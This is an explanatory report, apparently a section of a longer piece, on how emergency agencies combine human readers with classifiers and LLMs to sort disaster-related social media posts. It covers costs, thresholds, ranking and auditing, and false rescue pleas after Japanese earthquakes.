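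A few seconds of processing hardly matter for a post that then needs ten minutes of checking. They matter only if posts arrive faster than the program can process them and a queue builds up. More hardware can prevent that, but it is easier to add in a data centre than on a laptop in a flooded town. Molek and colleagues intend their small models for that second setting, but left speed and power consumption for later work.

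Processing speed was probably not the main limit even before current LLMs. PreventionWeb's *A new, open-source software that decrypts social media messages* describes a platform from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that can scan millions of texts and images a day. Researchers first used it in a real disaster after the 2021 earthquake in Haiti. One million items a day is about 42,000 an hour, or 14 times the stream in the example.

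### Earthquakes detected from tweets

The US Geological Survey (USGS) measured how quickly posts can reveal a disaster, which is a different task from finding the useful posts within one. Earle and colleagues counted tweets containing the word "earthquake". Their program compared the average count over a short recent period with the average over a longer one, and reported a possible earthquake when the short-term average jumped.

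In five months the program detected 48 earthquakes, with two false alarms. About 75% of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. The USGS catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes in the same period, so the program missed about 99% of them, though most of these were presumably felt by few people.

The USGS then ran such a system continuously. Earle, Guy and colleagues (2014) reported in *Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets* that it had detected two or three felt earthquakes a day for more than two years. Most detections took 20 to 120 seconds, and 9% were false. Scientific alerts could take up to 20 minutes, according to *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch*, a case study on a US government website. But the tweets gave only a rough location and no reliable magnitude, so they could not trigger official alerts or a response until seismologists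 had verified data.

These times are impressive, but they are weak evidence of how quickly software could find rescue requests. The program relied on thousands of people using the same word at once and did not have to understand individual tweets, whereas a family on a roof may write a single post unlike any other.

Seismologists have since found a source that doesn't depend on a social media platform. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre watches for surges in traffic to its own website and app, as Bossu described in a conference presentation. It typically detects a felt earthquake within 10 to 90 seconds. In 2024 it also collected 270,000 reports from people who felt one of 2,736 earthquakes, with a median collection time of seven minutes.

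### The slow start of a trained classifier

Timings per post exclude the time needed to prepare a classifier. Training one on the current disaster requires labelled posts from that disaster, and the labelling time depends on how long it takes to find enough examples of the rare categories.

The training tweets that Ativo and colleagues used from Hurricane Florence in 2018 contained 38 urgent requests among 4,384, or about one in 115. At half a minute per tweet, a person would expect to spend nearly five hours labelling about 580 tweets to find five requests, and could not find 50 in the whole set. In the tweets from the 2018 Kerala floods, one in 14 was an urgent request, so finding five would take about 35 minutes. An agency cannot know beforehand whether its disaster will be more like Florence or Kerala, and a raw stream contains a much smaller share of requests than either set.

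Training time ranges from seconds to hours. Jiang and Radenkovic's classifier took about two seconds to learn from 70,099 posts, so an operator could retrain it whenever new labels came in. Fine-tuning an LLM takes longer. The picture models took 1.3 to 2.4 hours on a graphics processor, and the Nürnberg team's models typically took 6 to 13 hours each, long enough to miss the first night of a flood.

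An LLM with written instructions can start with the first post because the agency can write its definitions months earlier. A BERT classifier trained on past disasters can also start then. Waiting for a classifier trained on the new disaster might be worthwhile if it were much more accurate, but Ativo and colleagues found that their small models, trained on both human and GPT-4o labels, beat GPT-4o prompted without examples in only some of the ten disasters. The main reason to switch to a small classifier later is probably that it runs cheaply and without an internet connection.

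### What access to X costs

Since 2023, the price of obtaining posts has changed more than the price of sorting them by program. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) describes the earlier arrangement, in which Twitter gave developers a free random sample of 1% of all tweets and a stream they could filter. Most large platforms offered nothing similar, so most research on crisis messages used Twitter.

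In February 2023, while rescuers were searching for survivors of the earthquake in Turkey and Syria, Twitter planned to charge at least $100 a month for API access. Fortune (2023) reported that this threatened tools volunteers were using in the response. The developer Kawamoto, whose earthquake bot had become popular after Japan's 2011 disaster, was ready to shut it down because the account earned nothing and $1,200 a year was too much.

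In the same week, the Turkish government restricted access to Twitter for about 12 hours. Opposition activists and aid groups told TIME that the restriction had delayed rescue work. An agency can therefore lose access to posts even if it has paid for it.

Twitter suspended academic access in March 2023. *UCE-FID* (2023) describes a system that searched tweets for food poisoning outbreaks, which its developers could no longer maintain with Twitter data as a result. Purohit and colleagues note that the restrictions made work harder for emergency practitioners as well as researchers. In May 2023, after New York's transit agency had stopped posting service alerts on Twitter, the company restored free access for public bodies that tweet emergency notifications, as Fortune reported. This helped agencies publish warnings but not monitor residents' posts.

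For a time, developers chose between X plans at $200 and $5,000 a month. On the cheaper plan, X cut off access for the rest of the month once a developer reached the limit, according to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* (2026). A team on that plan could therefore have had no access to posts during a flood late in the month.

X moved to charging per post in February 2026. In July 2026, it charged half a cent for each post read and one cent for each user profile, so a thousand posts cost $5, or up to $15 with the profile of every author. The stream in the example would cost $15 an hour, or $360 a day. An emergency agency would pay nothing in months without a disaster, so this pricing suits it better than a subscription.

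The terms contain several traps for an agency that uses the feed only in emergencies:

- X stops answering requests when prepaid credit runs out, as X's *How billing works* explains. Automatic top-ups happen at most once every five minutes, so a $25 top-up, which buys 5,000 posts, may not last through a burst.
- A spending limit blocks requests until the next billing cycle. A limit that a finance department sets in a quiet month could cut off the feed on the worst night of the year.
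- By late November 2026, X capped these plans at 3 million posts a month. The example stream fits within that. The 24 million tweets that Xiao and colleagues started from for Hurricane Harvey would have cost $120,000 and used up eight months' allowance.

It is also unclear which plan an emergency agency should use. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, quotes terms under which the new plan is meant for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, while commercial users need an Enterprise contract. X has kept access free for "for-good public utility apps", according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). A flood-monitoring tool seems to qualify, but an agency should get X to confirm this in writing before it needs the data.

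Charging per post also makes broad searches expensive. An agency can save money with narrower keywords, but keywords already missed two-thirds of the disaster-related tweets from affected areas in tests by Olteanu and colleagues. Excluding reposts is a safer way to save, and would more than halve the bill for the Harvey tweets, 57% of which were reposts.

Other platforms cost less but may not offer what an agency needs. Mastodon gives developers full freedom but has far fewer users, and Meta's Threads offers free access only to tools for analysis and posting, according to heise online. Neither gives access to posts on Facebook, which many more residents may use.

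### The cost of a two-day flood

Computing costs little by comparison. ChangeRadar's *xAI · Grok*, a page that tracks AI prices, listed xAI's Grok 4.3 in September 2026 at $1.25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $2.50 per million output tokens. If the instructions and the post together come to 600 tokens and the answer to 80, sorting 1,000 posts costs $0.75 for input and $0.20 for output, or about $1. A model that writes long reasoning before each answer could cost several times as much. A small classifier on the agency's own laptop costs almost nothing per post.

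The table compares three ways to triage posts during a flood, with 3,000 posts arriving every hour for 48 hours (144,000 in all). It assumes that labour costs $30 an hour, that the LLM passes 2.2% of posts, and that someone stays on duty to read those posts. It also assumes 50 hours of work to build a test set of 2,000 posts, each labelled by three people, and 100 hours of maintenance a year.

| | 17 readers | 5 readers | LLM and 1 reader |
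|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from X | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| Computing | – | – | $140 |
| Reading | $24,480 | $7,200 | $1,440 |
| Labelling a test set | – | – | $1,500 |
| Maintenance for a year | – | – | $3,000 |
| Total | $25,200 | $7,920 | $6,800 |
| Share of posts that anyone or anything reads | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Few agencies could find 17 readers for two days, so the realistic comparison is between the second and third columns, whose totals are close. The LLM has the advantage of covering the whole stream, although it will misclassify some posts. In a year without a disaster, the system still costs $3,000 to maintain, while the readers cost nothing unless they train. The table leaves out verification, which takes the same time per post whether a reader or the LLM found it.

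The maintenance estimate is the least certain, but automated triage does need maintenance. Ativo and colleagues couldn't exactly repeat an earlier test of GPT-4 because the version they needed was no longer available. They also found that the older GPT-4o consistently did better than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. An agency therefore can't assume that a newer model will sort its posts as well as the old one, and has to rerun its test set whenever a supplier retires the model it uses. Someone must also update keywords and renew access to each platform.

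The cost comparison changes when a VOST does the triage, because its volunteers are unpaid. But their hours are scarce, and reading posts leaves them less time to locate and check them.

None of the studies of human teams or classifiers discussed so far compares the costs of the two for the same disaster. Jiang and Radenkovic measured computing time in seconds but did not count the labour of labelling their posts. The wage bill and maintenance hours in the table will remain guesses until an agency logs the hours for both methods during the same event.

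## How should people and machines divide the work?

An agency that uses a classifier still needs people to read some posts, because in published tests classifiers missed too many urgent requests to work alone. The agency has to decide how many posts the classifier passes to its readers and what happens to the rest. Researchers have described hundreds of systems in which a program filters or orders posts for a person. But Purohit and colleagues note in their survey that emergency management has changed less than researchers hoped, partly because of agencies' policies and doubts about the quality of the information.

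### Choosing a threshold

A classifier passes a post on to a person if its confidence score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the wanted posts but gives people more to read. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50,000 posts arrive in a day, that 100 of them are rescue requests, and that a person needs 20 seconds to read one post. Suppose also that with a high threshold the classifier finds 70% of the requests and wrongly passes 0.2% of the other posts, and that with a low threshold it finds 90% and wrongly passes 2%.

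The loose threshold passes 90 requests and 998 of the 49,900 other posts, or 1,088 in all. The table compares it with the strict threshold and with reading every post.

| | Posts to read | Reading time | Requests found | Requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 170 | 57 minutes | 70 | 30 | 41% |
| Loose threshold | 1,088 | 6 hours | 90 | 10 | 8% |
| No filter | 50,000 | 278 hours | 100 | 0 | 0.2% |

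Finding more of the requests takes much more reading per request. With the strict threshold, a reader spends about 49 seconds per request found. Moving to the loose threshold adds 918 posts and 20 requests, or about 15 minutes of reading per extra request. The last ten requests are among the 48,912 posts that the loose threshold rejects, and finding them would take about 27 hours each.

Finding a stranded family is well worth fifteen minutes of a volunteer's time, so the loose threshold is clearly better here, even though 11 of every 12 posts it passes are irrelevant. Twenty-seven hours might also be worth it if finding the request saves a life, but reading every post would keep 12 people busy around the clock. They could probably help more people by checking the requests already found.

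We can write the choice as a rule. A person should read a post if

p × M > R

where p is the probability that the post is a rescue request, M is the cost of missing a request and R is the cost of reading one post. If missing a request is as bad as losing ten hours of reading time, M is 1,800 times R, so a person should read any post with a probability above 1 in 1,800. The posts between the two thresholds easily qualify, since 1 in 46 is a request. The posts below the loose threshold do not, at 1 in about 4,900. A classifier's score is rarely a reliable probability, so an agency has to find its threshold by counting hits and misses on labelled posts.

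The classifier assumed in this example is probably better than an agency could expect. Gemma2, one of the small LLMs that Molek and colleagues tested, found 82% of urgent requests and wrongly selected about 18% of other tweets. Here it would select about 9,060 posts, which would take 50 hours to read.

### When low precision stops being acceptable

The loose threshold is better only if a false alarm wastes little more than the time spent reading it. Suppose an agency had ten boats, each able to make 24 one-hour trips a day, and sent one to every post the classifier passed, in order of arrival. With the loose threshold, the 240 trips would cover less than a quarter of the 1,088 posts and reach about 20 of the groups that had asked for rescue. With the strict threshold, the boats could visit all 170 posts and reach 70 groups.

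Having a person read each post before a crew leaves prevents most of this waste, but it takes time. Suppose that every real request needs a ten-minute phone call, and that one in ten irrelevant posts looks genuine enough to need one as well. The calls then take about 32 hours with the loose threshold and 13 with the strict one. An agency that can keep only one caller on duty around the clock can make 24 hours of calls a day, so it might have to choose a threshold in between.

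Fatigue also reduces the benefit of a loose threshold. A reader who recognises 95% of the requests on the strict list finds about 67. To find as many on the loose list, the reader must recognise at least 74% of its 90 requests. Someone who falls below that after six hours would have found more requests on the shorter, strict list.

Some filtering probably helps readers, though. Experiments by Pandey and colleagues suggest that people become worse at recognising a category they have not seen for a while. Readers would see a request about once every 2.8 hours without a filter, and about once every four minutes with the loose threshold.

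### The machine ranks and people read from the top

If the machine sorts all posts by how likely they are to be requests for help, nobody has to set a threshold in advance. People read down the list until they run out of time. They see the most likely requests while they are still alert, and every extra volunteer lets the team read further.

In *Ranking of Social Media Alerts with Workload Bounds in Emergency Operation Centers*, Purohit, Castillo and colleagues (2018) studied how far down a ranked list of tweets is worth reading when the reader has a fixed amount of attention. They used tweets directed at response agencies during six crises, from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 to Hurricane Harvey in 2017. A tweet was relevant if it contained a request or question that the agency could deal with. Their program showed the reader the top k tweets every t minutes, a workload of 60 × k ÷ t alerts an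 hour. The table gives some of the values from an example in the paper.

| Alerts shown | Alerts an hour | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 every 60 minutes | 1 | 18% |
| Top 1 every 10 minutes | 6 | 48% |
| Top 2 every 20 minutes | 6 | 53% |
| Top 10 every 60 minutes | 10 | 73% |
| Top 10 every 20 minutes | 30 | 96% |
| Top 10 every 10 minutes | 60 | 99% |

The first few alerts each hour bring most of the benefit. Going from 1 to 10 alerts an hour raises recall by 55 percentage points, while going from 30 to 60 raises it by only 3. At six alerts an hour, showing two every 20 minutes finds slightly more than showing one every 10 minutes, because the program chooses from a larger pool, but a post may wait twice as long.

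An agency should not expect such high recall on a raw stream, since between 18% and 48% of the tweets in the six collections were relevant, compared with 0.2% in the 50,000-post example. Because the same workload also gave different recall in different crises, the researchers had their program recalculate the trade-off every hour from the previous 24 hours of tweets. They tested it on stored tweets and measured workload by counting alerts, so the test doesn't show how many alerts a person under stress can take in.

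Ranking still has a threshold at the point where the readers stop, and posts below it go unread. If a team reads 300 posts an hour and 300 higher-scoring posts arrive every hour, nobody will ever read a rescue request that starts with 350 posts above it. An agency could prevent this by raising a post's rank the longer it waits, or by having one reader work through the oldest unread posts. Ranking suits an operations centre that has a few readers, whose number changes during the event, and needs to see the most urgent posts first.

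### The machine discards and people read the rest

Discarding posts automatically gives people a list they can finish, which makes the workload easier to plan. It works well for posts that are almost certainly useless, such as exact copies and advertisements. But nobody sees a post the machine wrongly discards, and the losses add up when several filters run in a row. If four filters each kept 90% of the rescue requests and erred independently, only about 66% would reach a reader.

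Kaufhold, Rupp and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating information overload in social media during conflicts and crises*, tried out a system with several such filters. The system collected posts from Facebook, Google+, Twitter and YouTube by keyword. It could then drop posts that came from outside a chosen area, were older than a set number of hours (two by default), had a low quality score or were ones a classifier labelled irrelevant. It grouped the remaining posts into alerts by place and type of event.

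The classifiers were weak. The fire classifier agreed with the human labels on 73% of posts, and the flood classifier on 76%. Calling every flood post relevant would have matched the human labels 66% of the time. The researchers accepted this accuracy because they wanted to test the whole system, and they acknowledge that relying on a single labeller heavily biased the data.

The fire services of Dortmund and Hamburg each used the system for four weeks in spring 2017 alongside their normal work. Hamburg used it again that July during the G20 summit, when the city expected riots. Dortmund kept the same keywords throughout. One user there complained that the system had missed important events and that many of the posts it found were hours or days old and came from press offices. Hamburg revised its keywords regularly with help from technical experts, and its users were much more satisfied.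 During the summit, the fire service learned from the alerts about a train carrying thousands of protesters, so it could prepare.

This suggests that someone has to maintain the keywords during an event, but the evidence is limited. The two cities had different events and different amounts of technical help, and the researchers interviewed only ten people about the three trials. They interviewed another 11 after demonstrations and an exercise. Of the 21 interviewees, 13 had a positive attitude to the system. The average rating for the benefit of the alerts was 2.43 on a scale from 0 to 3, although the paper's text and table count the answers differently.

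The interviews are weaker evidence on speed and accuracy. Two users said the alerts were mostly no faster than other media and control room systems, though some news of road closures arrived sooner. The researchers did not time the alerts or count the posts the system missed.

Filtering by the quality score can discard useful posts, even though its criteria are sensible. Three experts rated 2,500 posts, and the program learned from their ratings how to weigh signs of quality such as follower numbers, verified accounts and links. Three users noticed that posts from authorities and the media tended to score higher than posts from residents, who might be eyewitnesses. The Elm Street post, sent from an ordinary account with no link or picture, would probably score low.

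Seven users criticised the system because they could not see how it reached its results. Some wanted to know how many posts each filter had removed, and one asked for access to the unfiltered posts. During the summit, Hamburg's staff also searched Twitter directly, which was sometimes faster. An agency that discards posts should therefore at least keep them searchable. Discarding works well for removing obvious rubbish early on, but not for choosing among possible rescue requests.

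### People label while the machine learns

Volunteers can also train the classifier during the disaster, as they did with AIDR. The agency can then define categories that no earlier data set contains, and the classifier can learn from people who know the area. The grant description *Award Abstract #2029692*, from COVID Info Commons, gives the example of a tweet that reads "Memorial is overloaded". A local reader knows this means that Memorial hospital has run out of beds, but a program might not.

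Priorities also differ from place to place. *A collaborative taxonomy of social media indicators for localised disaster response* (Carvalho, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 people in Ghana and Mauritius, including officials, aid workers and researchers, about which information mattered most. Among the indicators for vulnerable groups, respondents in Ghana rated "children" highest, at 4.58 out of 5, while those in Mauritius rated it only 1.85. The study proposes training classifiers on these local priorities but leaves that for later research, so it cannot show how much local categories would improve sorting.

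The best-documented deployment of this kind involved Citizen Helper, a system developed by researchers at four American universities. From March 2020 they used it for six months to find tweets about risks and precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Washington, D.C., area. The 120 volunteers came from student groups, charities and eight Community Emergency Response Teams, including that of Montgomery County in Maryland. Hughes, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Teaming for COVID-19 Response*, describe how it worked:

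1. Emergency staff helped choose the keywords, and the system collected matching tweets from the region.
2. Volunteers marked each tweet as relevant or not, and noted whether it concerned precautions or risky behaviour.
3. One classifier learned to recognise relevant tweets, and another learned to recognise the behaviours in them.
4. Volunteers received tweets that the classifiers had already labelled, and labelled them again.

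The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.73 for relevance and 0.81 for behaviour. These scores are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how well classifiers would find rescue requests, which are much rarer than remarks about crowds during a pandemic. Hughes and colleagues, who ran the project, report that it gave emergency staff near real-time information about risks, but they give no example of a decision that changed as a result.

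The team improved the system as it went along. When volunteers were shocked by the amount of swearing, for example, the engineers replaced common swear words with a neutral marker. Hughes and colleagues point out that a pandemic moves slowly and that other disasters may be over before such changes are possible. There may also be too little time to train the classifier, since the water in a flash flood might recede before volunteers have labelled enough rescue requests.

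Labels from past disasters can reduce delays in a new one. The Humanitarian & Social Informatics Lab's *Realtime Data Analytics System for Social Media, Web, and IoT Streams* describes a version of Citizen Helper for events with few labelled posts. This version combines many labels from earlier events with feedback from people working on the current one.

Labelling posts takes volunteer time that could go to reading them, and that time is scarce. Montgomery County had about 1,000 registered volunteers in 2023, but only 45 contributed regularly, according to Route Fifty's *AI helps responders mine social media for public safety insights*. If all 45 gave two hours on the day of the 50,000 posts, they could read about 16,200 of them, roughly a third. In the same time, they could read each of the 1,088 posts that pass the loose threshold about 15 times. In 2023 the county was still planning to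 use Citizen Helper in severe weather.

The classifier also learns from volunteers' mistakes. If volunteers forget a rare category, for example, they will mislabel its posts. Pandey and colleagues designed a method that chooses which posts to show next so that labellers are less likely to forget a category. They tested it in simulations using what they call an over-simplified model of human memory.

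This arrangement therefore suits emergencies that last for weeks, such as epidemics, droughts and the recovery from a large flood. It also suits an agency that needs categories nobody has labelled before. On the first night of a flood, an LLM with written instructions or a classifier trained on past disasters is a better choice.

### The machine decides and people audit a sample

The machine's labels can also go straight onto a map or into a report, with people checking only a sample. This takes the least labour and avoids delays during a surge, when a post can wait hours for a reader.

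The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has a platform that collects, filters and maps posts automatically. Lorini, Salamon and Castillo (2021) explain in *SMDRM* that it can run more copies of its software when the number of tweets rises, and that its models were trained on tens of thousands of labelled messages. Its first purpose was to add a layer of social media information to two flood forecasting services, one European and one global.

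After the 2021 earthquake in Haiti, the centre's scientists used the platform to add to the early assessment of the damage. In PreventionWeb's example, several accounts post about the same blocked road, and responders may then decide to look at the area more closely by satellite. One wrong label does little harm here, because the analyst looks for groups of posts and then checks another source. PreventionWeb's account gives no figures for accuracy or speed and doesn't describe any effect on the relief work, so the Haiti deployment shows that the platform can run during a real disaster, but not how well it works.

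Auditing is much less useful for rescue requests, because a random sample will rarely contain one. In the example, the loose threshold rejects 48,912 posts, 10 of which are requests. An auditor who reads 500 of them spends nearly three hours and has about a 10% chance of seeing a request. A 95% chance would require reading about 12,700 posts, which would take 70 hours.

Even a serious failure could go unnoticed. Suppose people in the flooded area start using words that were not in the classifier's training data, and its recall falls from 90% to 30%. The rejected posts would then include 70 requests, but a sample of 500 rejected posts would still miss all of them about half the time.

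Auditors can find more errors by checking posts that the system is more likely to have misclassified, such as those just below the threshold, those whose top two categories have similar scores, those with a street address and those in languages the system handles badly. These posts are not a random sample, so auditors cannot use them to estimate the total number of missed requests.

Automatic decisions thus suit damage maps, counts of posts and other parts of the general picture. An agency could use them for those purposes and rank the same posts for people looking for rescue requests. It can also have people check everything the machine selects, which removes false alarms but does not recover posts the machine missed. *Analyzing social media with crowdsourcing in Crowd4SDG* (2022) describes a project on social distancing in which volunteers checked that pictures from Twitter were relevant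 and that a program had located them correctly.

### Relying too much on the machine

People who check a machine's output may stop judging for themselves. In the 50,000-post example, the loose threshold is useful because it adds 20 lower-scored requests, but these lie among 898 irrelevant posts. A reader who has learned that low-scored posts are nearly always irrelevant may skim them and miss the requests. The agency would then spend six hours on reading and find no more requests than it would have with the strict threshold.

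Some evidence from emergency work suggests that checking a machine's labels affects people's confidence. For *Human-AI teaming during an ongoing disaster*, Stephens, Harris and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who had labelled disaster posts to train a classifier and had also corrected its labels. While training the classifier, the interviewees tended to treat it somewhat like a person they were teaching. When they corrected its labels, they became unsure whether they or the classifier was right. This doubt could lead volunteers to leave wrong labels in place, but interviews cannot show how often that happened.

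*Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* found something closer to blind trust in a simulated emergency, though the task was first aid, not sorting posts. In the experiment, 25 people with no first-aid training treated a bleeding mannequin while an early version of ChatGPT played the emergency call taker. Its instructions were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, but the participants followed them and considered them accurate and helpful. They reported high trust in the AI regardless of how well they had performed.

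Volunteers who sort posts should be less vulnerable because they can check the label against the post, whereas people without first-aid training have little to check an instruction against. But the experiment also suggests that it matters who leads, since the AI gave the orders and the participants responded passively. Volunteers could become similarly passive if a screen shows them the machine's label and asks them to confirm it. An agency could instead ask for their own judgement before showing the label, at least for possible rescue requests.

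Too little trust is also a problem, because readers who ignore a good ranking lose the time it could have saved. The VOST volunteers whom Fathi studied did not trust their software's analysis, and the fire service staff in the German trials were sceptical of quality scores that nobody could explain to them.

Neither the interviews nor the first-aid experiment measured how people read a ranked list of posts. An agency could test its own team by hiding known rescue requests at different points in the list. If readers find nearly all of the requests near the top but only half of those further down, they are relying too much on the ranking, or they are tired. Repeating the test with the same posts in random order, at the same point in a shift, would help show which.

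## Why can a correctly sorted post still mislead responders?

Neither a classifier nor a volunteer sorting posts checks whether a post is true, current or complete. "Rescue request" would be the right label for the Elm Street post whether three people were waiting upstairs, a neighbour had fetched them an hour earlier, or someone in another city had invented them. In the tests described so far, all three cases would count as successes. Some people in serious trouble also post nothing, so sorting posts cannot find them.

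### A false plea from Wajima

On 1 January 2024 an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, in Ishikawa Prefecture on Japan's west coast. At about 7 p.m. someone posted on X that his family was trapped under a collapsed house, and gave an address in the city of Wajima. A person living outside the prefecture saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured.

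In July 2024 the police arrested a 25-year-old company employee from Saitama Prefecture, next to Tokyo. He admitted the allegations and said he had wanted a lot of responses, The Japan Times reported. Police believe he made about a dozen such posts that day and copied the address from a map on his phone.

Better sorting would not have prevented this, because the plea gave a place, a danger and people who needed help. A good classifier should have selected it, and it convinced a human reader too.

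### What "10% false" means

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese state research body, tried to count false posts. Its program D-SUMM extracted reports of damage and need from 10% of all Japanese-language posts on X. In the first 24 hours after the earthquake, it extracted 16,739 reports, of which 1,091 concerned rescue. NICT judged 104 posts to be false, and dividing 104 by 1,091 gives the widely quoted figure of 10%.

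The figure is less solid than it sounds. According to *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, a summary on the website Nippon.com, researchers checked the requests against information about actual damage. NICT's own slides, Torisawa (2024), *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*, describe something more indirect. The researchers checked only the 254 posts that D-SUMM had flagged because another post contradicted them. They looked at four things:

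- whether the address existed
- what the original account posted afterwards
- whether the story matched hoaxes described in the news
- what a web search turned up, and whether X had suspended the account

Nobody checked on the ground, and Torisawa warns that the true number could be higher or lower. The table shows the results by the place named in the post.

| Place | Posts about rescue | Posts contradicting them | Posts flagged | Judged false |
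|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wajima | 306 | 5 | 150 | 0 |
| Suzu | 268 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Nanao | 101 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| "Ishikawa" only | 219 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The eight false posts about Suzu gave addresses that don't exist, and the 96 about Nanao matched hoaxes in the news. Overall, the flags had a precision of 41%. Their recall is unknown because nobody checked the more than 800 unflagged rescue reports.

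The count seems to have missed some false posts, because the Wajima row contains none, although police officers had followed a false plea to an address there. If D-SUMM's 10% was a random sample, there was about a 28% chance that it included none of a dozen posts. Even if it had included one, the address would have passed NICT's check, because the man had taken it from a map.

Comparing these figures with those for the 2016 earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, as officials and journalists often do, exaggerates the change. NICT found one false post and 573 rescue reports for 2016, but the reports followed the main shock, while the false post followed an earlier, weaker one. The false post was also the only post that D-SUMM had flagged after either shock, so NICT checked one post for 2016 and 254 for 2024. Torisawa still thinks it very likely that false posts have become more common,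 which seems right given how much copying went on after Noto.

Scaling up NICT's 10% sample would give roughly 1,000 false posts on the first day, but X gave the government a much larger figure. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) quotes the company's figure of about 21,000 posts related to "rescue requests" in a list of false or misleading content. The white paper doesn't include X's counting method, so the figure may include copies and warnings about hoaxes, and may cover a longer period.

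### Copied pleas

Much of the false material came from people who copied pleas they had seen. Shibuya and Nakazato (2024), in *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, looked for near-identical texts among Japanese-language posts on X from 1 to 3 January. In preliminary results, they found 54 texts, each posted by at least ten accounts. These had 3,938 copies in total, including 1,742 of the most popular text. Some copies were condolences and others were rescue requests, with real or invented addresses.

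Accounts whose profiles were probably not in Japanese posted 91.9% of the copies. The likely motive was money, since X paid users based on how many views their posts got. The journalist Jun Hori, whose book is reviewed in *Disaster and Disinformation*, says that a few million views earn only about 10,000 yen.

Copying undermines two methods that agencies rely on, searching by keyword and filtering by account. In a search for "#SOS" or "#help" in Japanese, 70% of the posts would have come from accounts of this kind. But an agency that excluded all of these accounts could miss foreign residents and tourists who need rescuing.

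Copying also makes it unsafe to treat several posts as confirmation of each other. The 96 false posts about Nanao probably repeated one story, since a single contradicting post was enough to flag them all. Shibuya and Nakazato found that words typical of one group of copied posts included "Nanao", "trapped" and "son". An analyst who saw dozens of accounts reporting the same trapped boy might reasonably have believed the story. Grouping near-identical posts first would have reduced the 96 to one or two pleas to check.

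A copy of a family's true plea for help can still mislead responders. The person who copied it can't answer questions about the family, and copies keep circulating after a crew has rescued them. To learn whether a request is still current, someone has to find the original account and read its later posts, but most classifiers see one post at a time.

### How DISAANA and D-SUMM flagged contradictions

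NICT had worked on false rumours long before Noto. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, it built DISAANA, a program that answers questions such as "What is in short supply in Kumamoto?" from recent tweets. It used about 300 million stored paraphrases to match phrases such as "there is not enough water" to questions about shortages (Ohtake, 2015, *DISAster-information ANAlyzer (DISAANA) for SNS*). It found places by matching the text against 3.4 million addresses and place names.

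D-SUMM, which followed in 2016, merged similar reports and sorted them by place. Both programs also searched for posts that contradicted a report. In an example from *WISDOM X, DISAANA and D-SUMM* (Mizuno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2016), the program displays a tweet about acid rain at a petrochemical complex beside another calling the story a false rumour. The user decides which to believe.

In early 2015, NICT tried DISAANA in two cities in Miyazaki Prefecture, where 115 residents posted messages about imaginary damage and 15 officials in another room used the program to direct a response. The officials found it useful, but participants raised concerns about how to tell whether information was authentic. The exercise couldn't settle that question because the residents had been asked to make up the damage.

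The programs produced some useful information in real disasters. During floods in northern Kyushu in July 2017, officials in Oita Prefecture sent more staff to two towns because many posts there described damage. They also learned from Twitter that a railway bridge had washed away and told the railway company, which didn't know. But one official said it was hard to judge from the posts what was urgent.

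The contradiction check works only if somebody posts a denial, and responders may read a false plea before anyone has questioned it. The denial can also be wrong. After the Noto earthquake, NICT for the first time found posts that dismissed true posts as hoaxes. This most likely happened in Wajima, where NICT judged none of the 150 flagged posts false. A crew that trusted the flags there could have ignored people who needed help.

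### AI-generated and recycled pictures

Generative AI has made it easier to invent evidence. After the earthquake off Aomori in northern Japan on 8 December 2025, TikTok users posted apparently AI-generated news videos that placed the epicentre in Tokyo Bay and reported a record tsunami in Miyagi, according to Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). Other users passed off footage of past tsunamis as new.

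A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto on 28 July 2026 and caused an explosion at a shopping mall. A plea on X from someone supposedly buried alive drew more than 300,000 views, but its address didn't exist. *"외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (Seol, 2026) describes this plea, based on reports by the broadcaster NHK, and also describes AI-made videos that imitated real newscasts about the mall. People also reposted mall footage from the Noto earthquake as if it were new. The 2016 hoax about a lion escaping from Kumamoto's zoo came back too, according to CNA's *熊本7.1強震假消息流竄 舊災情照獅子逃脫文再現* (2026).

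Some false posts contained a true element. Someone apparently used AI to alter a press photograph of a real resident of the disaster area, according to News On Japan's *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online*. Another person collected money by claiming that their mother, a restaurant worker at the mall, had died at home. The restaurant's operator told Jiji Press (*Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake*, 2026) that all its employees there were safe.

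AI-made pictures may not be the main problem for rescue crews, though. The false pleas for help from Wajima and Kumamoto could have done the same harm with text alone. In Kumamoto, recycled footage from earlier disasters was also more common than AI fakes, according to *SNSのウソ画像を見破る方法* (2026), a summary of press reports on the personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. Fabricated videos probably do more damage to people's general understanding of the situation, for example by persuading them that a tsunami has hit a town it never reached.

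### Locating and dating a picture

People who check pictures usually start by searching for earlier copies. If the same photograph appeared online before the disaster, they can stop checking. Otherwise, to find where the photographer stood, they compare details such as shop signs, rooflines and the course of a river with maps and satellite images.

Dating a picture is harder than locating it, and a correct location proves little if the photograph shows last year's flood. Checkers look for details that don't fit the season or the weather. After the Kumamoto earthquake in July, one post presented footage from the January Noto earthquake as current, but people could tell it was old from the survivors' clothes and the look of the streets.

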